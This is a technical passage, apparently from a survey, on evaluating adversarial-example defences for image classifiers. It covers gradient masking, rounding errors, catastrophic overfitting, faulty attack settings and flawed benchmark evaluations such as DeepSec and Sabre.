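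These images would defeat a Defense-GAN that always found the closest picture. The actual Defense-GAN uses imprecise gradient descent, which moves the adversarial image to a slightly different picture and often undoes the attack. The researchers therefore had to use BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of images. Defense-GAN's remaining protection came from errors in its search, not from the principle behind it.

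### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common masking was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They excluded two certified defences and one that claimed only black-box robustness. They tested each defence under the threat model in its own paper. The table gives results for each defence alone, without any adversarial training that its designers had added.

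| Defence | Test | Claimed accuracy | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 0.031 | no accuracy claim | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 0.031 | one-step attacks only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
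| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 | 70% to over 95%, by model | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The first seven relied on masking. Athalye and colleagues count six of them as fully broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken.

The input transformations included cropping, JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of clean images. EOT was enough to defeat cropping, and BPDA did the same for compression. The patch method is both random and non-differentiable, so defeating it required both techniques. Its designers had failed to break it with white-box attacks, and they attributed this to the attacker not knowing the random choices.

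Random resizing and padding has about 12,500 possible outcomes for each image. Its designers had attacked a small fixed set of outcomes and dismissed an attack on a much larger set as computationally impossible. But EOT doesn't need to try every outcome, because it draws a fresh sample at each step. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

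Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's neighbours are spaced. Its designers proposed it as a way to recognise adversarial examples, but didn't call it a defence. They tried to evade their own detector by adding a term to the attack's loss, and failed every time. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, without targeting the detector. The detector passed 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

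BPDA reduces PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues measured with SPSA. The two attacks use unrelated methods, so the similar results support the low figure, although the two studies quote different original figures for the defence (75% and 46%).

The two defences that held up both train on adversarial examples. One is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The other, cascade adversarial training, uses an iterative attack to make adversarial examples for one network and adds them to the training images of a second. Its designers had tested it with a strong attack from the start and claimed little robustness. At ε = 0.015, it kept 16% accuracy, while ordinary adversarial training kept over 70%.

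Nine papers from one year are weak evidence of how common masking is among defences in general. But authors and reviewers missed it in most of these papers, even though every one argued for robustness to white-box attacks.

### Thermometer encoding, step by step

Thermometer encoding was designed to stop networks from responding to pixels in a nearly linear way, which Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the encoding unchanged, and raising it past 0.7 turns one 0 into a 1. The encoding's derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist.

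Since ordinary PGD couldn't run on such a network, the designers wrote their own attack for the encoded input. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50% at ε = 0.031. Adversarial training with the same attack raised accuracy under the attack to 80%, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues achieved.

Athalye and colleagues applied BPDA. In the backward pass, they replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that rises steadily once the pixel passes the threshold, so the code appears to change smoothly with the pixel. Without adversarial training, the network's accuracy fell to 1% at half the budget and 0% at the full budget. With adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 80% to 30%.

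That 30% is well below what adversarial training achieves on a network with no encoding. The encoding therefore did harm, probably because it forced the designers to train against a weak attack. There was already a sign of this weakness in their own results, where adversarial examples made for an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%.

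### Probabilities that round to 0 and 1

Masking can also arise even when every operation in a network has a derivative. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a class's logit is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted if it is the true class. Suppose the true class has a logit of 120 and the only other class has a logit of 0. The other class's probability is about e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as exactly 0 and the true class's probability as 1. Both derivatives are then 0. The backward pass multiplies by these zeros, so the derivative for every pixel is also 0.

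Multiplying logits of 1.2 and 0 by 100 would produce the same zero gradients without changing the classifier's robustness. The margin loss avoids this problem because its derivatives with respect to the two logits are always −1 and +1.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of this kind is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as a general defence. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before exponentiating. A higher temperature gives more even probabilities. The method has three steps:

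1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it assigns to each training image, still at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities at the same temperature, then set T back to 1 for normal use.

Papernot and colleagues used an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, under the ℓ0 norm, and aims for a particular wrong class. Distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also shrank the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which Papernot and colleagues took as evidence of a smoother classifier, whose output changes little when the pixels change. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

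The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gave a simpler explanation for the tiny gradients. During training the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. When T returns to 1, the division stops but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits' absolute values summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. At that size the probabilities round to 0 and 1.

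Carlini and Wagner's main change to the attack was to divide the logits by T again before computing the gradient. With two other small changes, the ℓ0 attack on the distilled network reached its target class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that this comparison favors the ordinary network, because they had tuned the attack for distilled ones.

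In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature T from 1 to 100. The success rate of the older attack fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, which makes robustness look as if it grows with temperature. But with their own ℓ2 attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Dividing the logits by T repaired other attacks but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner said they didn't know why.

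Papernot and colleagues later extended the method to deal with its numerical instabilities, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

### Ballot readers with no defence

Probabilities can round off even without an added defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found the same failure in ordinary classifiers that read votes. American voting machines scan paper ballots and classify each bubble as "mark" (filled in) or "blank". The researchers trained six common types of model on greyscale scans of 40 by 50 pixels, but didn't test the software of any real voting machine. One training set had only clearly filled or clearly empty bubbles. A second added more than 400,000 artificial marks close to the borderline.

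They then ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 on 500 marks and 500 blanks that each model classified correctly. On a ResNet-20 trained on the clear bubbles, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. On a smaller convolutional network, it was exactly zero for all 500 marks but for none of the blanks. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros by repeating the last steps of the calculation by hand for two borderline marks. One had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave a smaller probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ and a gradient above zero. The other had logits of 49.2 and −48.6. Its smaller probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the division returned 0, so the gradient was also zero. Graphics processors often use a faster, less precise number format, which can make zeros more frequent. Random starts didn't reliably solve the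 problem, because the gradient could be zero at the new point too.

The remedy was to replace cross-entropy in Auto-PGD. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator, which is the margin loss. The table gives accuracy on the same kind of sample of 1,000 clear bubbles:

| Model and training set | Loss | ε = 8/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
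| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | margin | 100% | 92.1% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, borderline marks added | cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| | margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small network, borderline marks added | cross-entropy | 82.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | margin | 82.4% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, borderline marks added | cross-entropy | 100% | 2.0% | 45.3% |
| | margin | 100% | 2.3% | 0% |

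At ε = 255/255 the attacker may replace the whole image, so any result above zero in the last column means the attack failed. The ResNet-20 in the second pair of rows also seemed to become more robust as the budget grew from 8/255 to 32/255, which is impossible because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

The first pair of rows shows that masking doesn't prove a classifier weak. Every image had a zero gradient under cross-entropy, so that result gave no information about robustness either way. With a loss that gave usable gradients, the network still kept 100% accuracy at 8/255, because telling a filled bubble from an empty one is easy and the classes are far apart.

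Small errors matter more in counting ballots than in most applications. Mahmood and colleagues calculated that in a race with a 2% margin that 12% of voters leave blank, a perturbation on every ballot could reverse the result if it worked one time in ten. But printing and scanning weakened the attacks, and some models resisted every printed perturbation that was too faint to notice.

They believe this is the first report of gradient masking in models without a defence. Whether it is the first depends on how strictly one defines the term, since Biggio and colleagues had already observed nearly flat outputs in their undefended malware detectors in 2013.

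### Rounding errors short of zero

Rounding can give an attack the wrong gradient well before every derivative reaches zero. If the logits are 20 for "cat", the true class, and 0 for "dog", the probability of "dog" is 2 × 10⁻⁹, which a 32-bit number can store. The probability of "cat" is 1 minus that, but 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so it rounds to exactly 1. The derivative with respect to the cat logit is then 0 instead of −2 × 10⁻⁹.

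Suppose brightening a pixel raises the cat logit at a rate of 3 and the dog logit at a rate of 1. Brightening the pixel widens the margin, so an attacker should darken it. The exact derivative of the loss is −2 × 10⁻⁹ × 3 + 2 × 10⁻⁹ × 1 = −4 × 10⁻⁹, which has the correct sign. The computed derivative is 0 × 3 + 2 × 10⁻⁹ × 1 = 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is positive. PGD uses only the sign, so it brightens the pixel by a full step.

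Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how large such errors can be. They depend mainly on the gap Δ between the two highest logits. An earlier loss by Yu and colleagues, MIFPE, divides all the logits by Δ before computing cross-entropy and treats Δ as a constant in the backward pass, so the gap is always 1. The new analysis looks for the best gap, t, instead of assuming that 1 is right. In the worst case, the relative error while the classifier is still correct is inversely proportional to

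(t / Δ) · (1 − probability of the top class)

With two classes, the second factor is 1/(1 + eᵗ), and the product is largest when t is about 1.28. If the gap between the cat and dog logits is left at 20, the product is nearly seven million times smaller than its maximum.

Yu and colleagues report that their new loss gives lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR or MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They regard rounding as a fundamental cause of cross-entropy's poor results. Rounding is unlikely to be the only cause, because even an exact gradient of cross-entropy can lead an attack towards a correctly classified image instead of a misclassified one.

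### Masking that training produces

Adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking. Training against PGD takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, so engineers often use a single FGSM step instead. The network can then lower its training loss either by becoming more robust or by curving its output so that FGSM's one long step lands on an input it still classifies correctly. The margin in the one-pixel example has this shape.

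*Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the term "catastrophic overfitting" for the sudden switch from the first outcome to the second. Accuracy under PGD falls to 0%, even on the training images. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared the losses that FGSM and PGD reach during training. The two were similar at first, but PGD's later became much higher because the network's output had become sharply curved near the images and FGSM's straight-line approximation no longer held. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also found catastrophic overfitting in training with a single step of DeepFool.

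Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse on CIFAR-10. In one run, accuracy under 10 steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training images). When Pan repeated the training and saved the network every 25 batches, the main drop took only 75 batches. Meanwhile, accuracy rose both on clean images and under FGSM. Even three steps of PGD gave a misleading result, with accuracy climbing to 86% while accuracy under ten steps collapsed.

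A researcher who trains such a network and tests it only with a weak attack may therefore greatly overstate its robustness. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained networks with more than twenty methods, three times each under identical conditions. One method, ELLE, averaged 50.7% on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD and 32.5% under AutoAttack. The standard deviation was 3.5 points under PGD and 25.3 under AutoAttack. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce the AutoAttack figures, and the failed run must have scored much like the others under PGD.

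Researchers disagree about why the collapse happens. Pan attributes it to drift in the weights. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness, so minimizing the loss does little to reverse the drift. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network loses features that several classes share. These accounts describe different aspects of the collapse, and more than one may be right.

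Pan's account at least leads to a working remedy. The running average of the weights stayed robust through the collapse, so Pan resets the weights to that average whenever accuracy under 10-step PGD drops too far. With the reset, four runs on CIFAR-10 finished without a collapse and averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas half the runs without it collapsed. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training without added loss terms that keep the logits for clean and attacked images close together.

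### Unstable runs of TRADES

Multi-step training can also go wrong, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, discovered. TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training that minimises

cross-entropy on the clean image + β · (largest difference between the outputs for the clean and attacked images)

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant β sets the weight given to robustness. During training, a 10-step attack searches for the perturbation that makes the difference largest.

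Li and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and changed only the random seed. The table compares two of the runs:

| Run | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable run scores higher than the other under PGD, but its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is half as high. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found far more adversarial examples than PGD did. Researchers commonly save the version of the network that scores highest under PGD during training, which favours versions with masked gradients.

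Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 3, all 10 runs were unstable with batches of 128 images, 7 of 10 were with batches of 256, and none were with batches of 512. With β = 1, every CIFAR-100 run was unstable at every batch size, while runs with β = 6 were nearly always stable. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where 1 of 18 runs was unstable with batches of 256. That fits the results of Chen and Gu, whose TRADES network for CIFAR-10 was no less accurate under RayS than under PGD.

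The second term of the loss is probably the cause. It rewards the network for producing similar outputs for clean and attacked images, and the network can do this by making the attack fail. In some epochs of an unstable run, training accuracy was higher on attacked images than on clean ones, so the attack was helping the classifier. Logit pairing, an older method that also pulled the two outputs together, fell out of use because it masked gradients.

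Some runs recovered on their own after a batch that changed the weights by an unusually large amount. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the images in ten batches whenever a measure of the attack's convergence indicated a problem. On the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. Most of their experiments kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual in practice. When they lowered it during training, all three runs with β = 1 were still unstable, but none of the six runs with β = 3 or 6 were.

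## Weak attack settings and faulty code

An evaluator's mistakes can make an attack miss adversarial examples, which raises the reported accuracy, even when the classifier's gradients are usable. The attack may stop too early, take steps that are too short, maximise an unsuitable loss or run on the wrong network, or the code may contain a bug.

### Steps and restarts

Suppose an evaluator runs PGD at ε = 8/255 with ten steps of 0.5/255, starting from the clean image. No pixel value can move by more than 10 × 0.5/255 = 5/255, so the evaluator has tested a budget of 5/255 and reported it as 8/255. On a linear classifier, this attack lowers the margin by only five eighths as much as the full budget allows, for example by 0.5 instead of 0.8. The evaluator would then count every image with a margin between 0.5 and 0.8 as robust, although it is vulnerable at 8/255.

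A random start doesn't help when the steps are too small. Suppose an attack takes ten steps of 0.5/255 to push a pixel value upwards, and the pixel starts uniformly at random within ε = 8/255 of its original value. The attack reaches the upper edge only if the pixel started at least 3/255 above the original, which happens five times in sixteen. On average the pixel ends up about 4.2/255 above the original, compared with 5/255 when the attack starts from the clean image. To guarantee reaching the edge from any start, the steps must add up to at least 2ε. Ten steps of 2/255 are enough, and they take the same amount of computation as ten steps of 0.5/255.

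FGSM, by contrast, always reaches the edge of the budget in its single step. That step can pass over adversarial examples inside the budget, so an evaluator who runs only FGSM can miss them.

Some attack code finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that the classifier gets right. This can happen with the one-pixel image from earlier, whose margin is 0.02 − d + 10d². PGD with a step size of 0.04 first moves d to 0.04, where the margin is −0.004 and the classifier is wrong. The slope there is still negative, so the next step moves d to 0.08, where the margin is 0.004 and the classifier is right again. The attack then alternates between these two points, so code that checks only the final image reports success after nine steps and failure after ten. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*, a comparison of attack software, that many implementations return the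 last image instead of the best one.

Leaving out random restarts weakens an attack most when the loss has many small peaks. If one random start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, a single run succeeds 0.1% of the time. A hundred runs succeed at least once 9.5% of the time, and 10,000 runs almost always do.

### Logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing is a defence that failed because of these settings. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits for an image and its attacked version, by minimising

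Loss(x, y) + λ · D( z(x), z(x + δ) )

Here z gives the logits, D measures the distance between two sets of logits, λ is the weight on that distance, and δ is the perturbation that an attack found during training. On ImageNet at ε = 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under a targeted attack, compared with 1.5% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, began with the defenders' code and one of their released networks. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 significantly lowered the network's accuracy. They then wrote a standard version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network chose the attacker's target class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

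Plots of the loss around individual images showed that the defence sometimes made the loss lower and bumpier close to the original image. This may be why 20 steps had failed, since PGD needed more steps to get out of these regions. At the full budget, the defended network was still no more robust than an ordinary one.

The defenders acknowledged the result, but told Engstrom and colleagues that the figures in the defense paper came from other, unreleased networks. The re-test therefore doesn't directly refute the 27.9%, but it shows that the published code and weights don't give similar robustness.

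Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, extended the test to two cheaper methods from the same paper, neither of which needs adversarial examples in training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits for pairs of unmodified images more alike, and logit squeezing keeps all logits small. Mosbach and colleagues had to train these networks themselves because the defenders had not released any. They searched over PGD's step size and number of steps, then added restarts. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3:

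| Training method | PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | PGD, 200 steps of about 0.2 | The same with 10,000 restarts | SPSA, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

The first column uses the default settings. Forty steps of 0.01 add up to 0.4, which is more than the budget, so checking whether the steps could cover the budget would not have exposed the problem. The better settings lowered logit squeezing's accuracy by 31.6 points, and the restarts lowered it by another 34. SPSA was a weaker attack than well-tuned PGD, probably because it estimates slopes from nearby points, and a bumpy loss makes those estimates unreliable too.

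Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss that each of 10,000 restarts of the attack reached on individual images. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above 2.3 guarantees a wrong answer, because the true class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. On some images, the attack passed that value only from certain starting points.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, the same kind of tuning reduced logit squeezing's accuracy under attack from 27.0% to 1.7%. The accuracy of a network the defenders had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

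Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two methods that need little computation. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the strongest attack was 10.7%, compared with 7.3% for the best network with adversarial training alone. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this small gain was real or whether the bumpier loss still kept the attack from finding adversarial examples. The failure of the ImageNet network therefore shows that the gains originally reported were much too large, but not that the idea is worthless.

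### The same attack in different libraries

Most evaluators take their attacks from a software library and often keep the default settings. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. The implementations came from six libraries and from the attacks' original authors. Each run could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

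They scored each implementation by its curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner, which leaves a smaller area A under it. The best curve, with area A*, uses the smallest perturbation that any of the implementations found for each image. If c is the clean accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, then

optimality = (c · ε₀ − A) / (c · ε₀ − A*)

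An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%, and one that always matches the best known perturbation scores 100%. Suppose c is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.1, so c · ε₀ is 0.09. If the best curve has an area of 0.03 and an attack's curve has an area of 0.06, the attack scores (0.09 − 0.06) / (0.09 − 0.03) = 50%.

Auto-PGD appears near both ends of the ranking, depending on who wrote the code:

| Test | Implementation | Optimality | Difference in settings |
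|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | original | 90.9% | one start |
| | ART library | 26% | five starts |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | AdvLib library | 95.9% | DLR loss |
| | original | 36.2% | cross-entropy |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | AdvLib library | 97.0% | DLR loss |
| | original | 39.1% | cross-entropy |

The score covers the whole curve, so these gaps are not differences in robust accuracy at 8/255. They are still far larger than the differences between most competing attacks.

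The ℓ1 result is partly due to the limit on passes. To find the smallest successful perturbation with a fixed-budget attack, Cinà and colleagues planned ten searches at different values of ε, with 200 passes each. Five starts of that length take 1,000 passes, so the run reaches the 2,000-pass limit after two values of ε. An evaluator who tests one ε without such a limit would normally gain from the extra starts.

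The choice of loss is a more worrying difference, because readers can't tell it from the attack's name. Two evaluators could both report testing with Auto-PGD but have used different losses. The loss may not explain the whole gap on ImageNet, though, since the same two implementations gave similar results on CIFAR-10. The tests on ballot readers by Mahmood, Verma and colleagues are clearer evidence of the loss's effect, because only the loss changed.

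One-step attacks scored poorly, as expected. Even with a search over perturbation budgets, FGSM reached only 62.9% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, compared with 97.6% for targeted Auto-PGD.

Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors. One implementation of DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and one version of FMN crashed while projecting an image. A wrong default is harder to notice than a crash because it produces a believable number, which gives the evaluator no reason to look for a fault.

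### DeepSec

Ling and colleagues presented DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They tested 16 attacks against 13 defences and judged all the defences "more or less" effective. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, found that Ling and colleagues had generated the adversarial examples on an undefended network and then tested the defended networks on them. They had therefore run only transfer attacks, although they described the setting as white-box.

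*Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019), a public complaint on the project's code page, compares testing defenses without running every attack on each one to inventing a computer that stores the bytes of each number in a strange order. No existing malware would run on that computer, but that wouldn't make it more secure.

The DeepSec team replied that their paper had stated at the start its assumption that the attacker knows the network but doesn't know about the defence. They added that an attack designed for one defence depends on the attacker's skill, and nobody can prove it is the best possible. Carlini answered that the abstract and conclusions should then say the results covered only transfer attacks. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work in the white-box setting.

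The team's point about skill is fair, and it applies to every attack that fails. But even ordinary PGD, run directly on the defended network, would have been a much better test, and it takes no special skill.

Carlini also found faults in all four attack implementations he examined. DeepSec's FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3, while his own version succeeded on 66% against the same network. JSMA, an ℓ0 attack, succeeded 76% of the time in DeepSec and 95% with an existing public implementation. DeepSec's PGD succeeded 82.4% of the time, although earlier work had reported 100%.

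The DeepSec team raised their figures further by averaging each defence's accuracy over all the attacks and ranking defences by the result. An attacker needs only one attack that works. If three attacks leave a network with 90%, 80% and 10% accuracy, the average is 60%, but true robust accuracy is at most 10%. DeepSec's averages also mixed attacks under different norms.

Another comparison made a weak attack look strong because the team tested defences only on the adversarial examples that had fooled the undefended network. Against one defence, a one-step attack that aims for the least likely class succeeded on 39% of its examples, while its iterative version succeeded on only 16.3%. But the one-step attack was tested on just 134 examples and the iterative one on 1,000, so the iterative attack fooled the defence with about three times as many examples (163, compared with about 52).

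One faulty implementation made a good defence look less robust than it was. *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (Carlini, 2019) lists three ways DeepSec departed from the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues: it mixed clean images into the training loss, used a much smaller network, and trained for 20 epochs instead of 83. DeepSec then ranked this defence below a weaker form of adversarial training.

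The team admitted they had mixed in the clean images carelessly and promised to fix it, though they doubted it had weakened the defence. They said the small network and short training gave the only fair comparison, because every defence used them. Mądry joined the discussion and largely agreed with Carlini. He said that mixing in clean images does make networks less robust. He thought equal conditions could be a valid basis for comparison, but only if the other settings suited those conditions and no defence was crippled.

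### Sabre

Five years later the same conference accepted Sabre, a defence that removes noise from an image before classifying it. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, noticed that the Sabre paper's figures could not be right. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5, but at that ε an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, which limits any classifier to 10%. It also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%).

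Sabre's designers attributed the second result to the defence removing noise from the images. Carlini replied that, if so, an attack that changes nothing would have been stronger than the ones they used.

The cause was a bug, and Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses*, describes what happened as the designers tried to repair the defence:

1. The evaluation code wrapped Sabre's image processing in BPDA, which replaces an operation's derivative with that of a smooth substitute. Removing the wrapper, a change to one line, reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The processing evidently had a usable derivative, and the wrapper had been throwing it away.
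2. The designers said their first code release was incomplete and published a new version with an added rounding step. This step did need BPDA, but the new code didn't apply it. Adding the wrapper, again in one line, reduced robust accuracy to below baseline levels.
3. The designers changed the defence once more, with a patch of about 300 lines. Disabling one line during the attack brought robust accuracy back to 0%.

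Using BPDA therefore caused one failure, and omitting it caused another. Including a well-known technique isn't enough to make a test reliable, because the technique has to match what the code does.

The designers said they had left the rounding step out of the paper for lack of space and because it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that the paper should have described the step if the defence needed it, and that the defence was already broken if it did not. He also reported asking the designers for details of their third version six times in six weeks before he published. His account is one side of the dispute, but he published the first two one-line changes in full, so readers can check them.

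The conference's reviewers had made a similar mistake the year before Sabre. They accepted a paper claiming that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other.

### Sampling error

Evaluators often test only part of a dataset to save time, which adds random error. If a classifier's accuracy under an attack is p and the evaluator tests n randomly chosen images, the standard error of the result is

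√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a figure of 50% on 1,000 images, the standard error is √(0.25 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 53%. With 100 images, the standard error is 5 points.

Differences between two defences are even less certain. If each has a standard error of 1.6 points and the evaluator draws separate images for each, the difference has a standard error of 2.2 points. Using the same images for both greatly reduces this error. Suppose that, out of 1,000 shared images, only the first network classifies 30 correctly under attack, and only the second classifies another 10 correctly. The first network then leads by 2 points, with a standard error of only 0.6 points.

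Some published gains are too small to be meaningful. On Tiny ImageNet, Mosbach and colleagues measured 16.3% accuracy under attack with adversarial training and 16.5% after adding logit pairing, a difference of two images out of the 1,000 they tested.

Sampling error is as likely to raise a measured accuracy as to lower it, but selecting the best of several results biases the reported figure upward. For example, if ten networks each have a true robust accuracy of 50% and each is tested on its own 1,000 images, the highest measured accuracy will be about 52.4% on average.

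When Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM test 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The random choice of 1,000 images would account for a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, so something else must also have varied between runs. DeepSec reported no error bars, and this much variation made many of its comparisons between attacks meaningless.

### Limited computing power

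A test can be weak because computation is limited, not because someone made a mistake. Mosbach and colleagues' strongest attack on MNIST used 200 steps from each of 10,000 starts, or up to two million gradients per image, which is feasible for a small network that classifies digits. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet they used 400 steps and 100 starts, a fiftieth as many gradients, presumably because larger networks take longer to run.

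An evaluator with little computing power can still report a correct upper limit on robust accuracy by stating the attack's number of steps, step size, loss and number of restarts. A ten-step attack is also a reasonable way to monitor a network during training, when the result won't be published. The mistake is to present such a figure as the network's robust accuracy. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini suggests at least 1,000 steps as a safe starting point, and observes that no reasonable threat model allows an attacker 10 or 100 steps but not 1,000. A claim about the defence therefore can't assume a step limit that comes only from the evaluator's hardware.

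Many of the documented failures could have been avoided with almost no extra computation. Correcting Sabre's code took one line, and choosing a different loss or a larger step adds almost nothing to the running time. Testing logit pairing with 100 steps instead of 20 takes five times as much computation, but that is still a modest amount for checking a claim to the state of the art.

When computing power is the real constraint, adding more measurably improves the results of an attack. Scionis and colleagues compared their sets of ℓ1 attacks with AutoAttack on the 13 models they held back for checking. With 4,000 queries per image, their set matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 models, and with 12,000 it did so on all 13.

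## Adaptive attacks

An attack can have enough steps, a sensible step size and correct code, and still fail because part of the defence interferes with it. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, using full knowledge of how it works.

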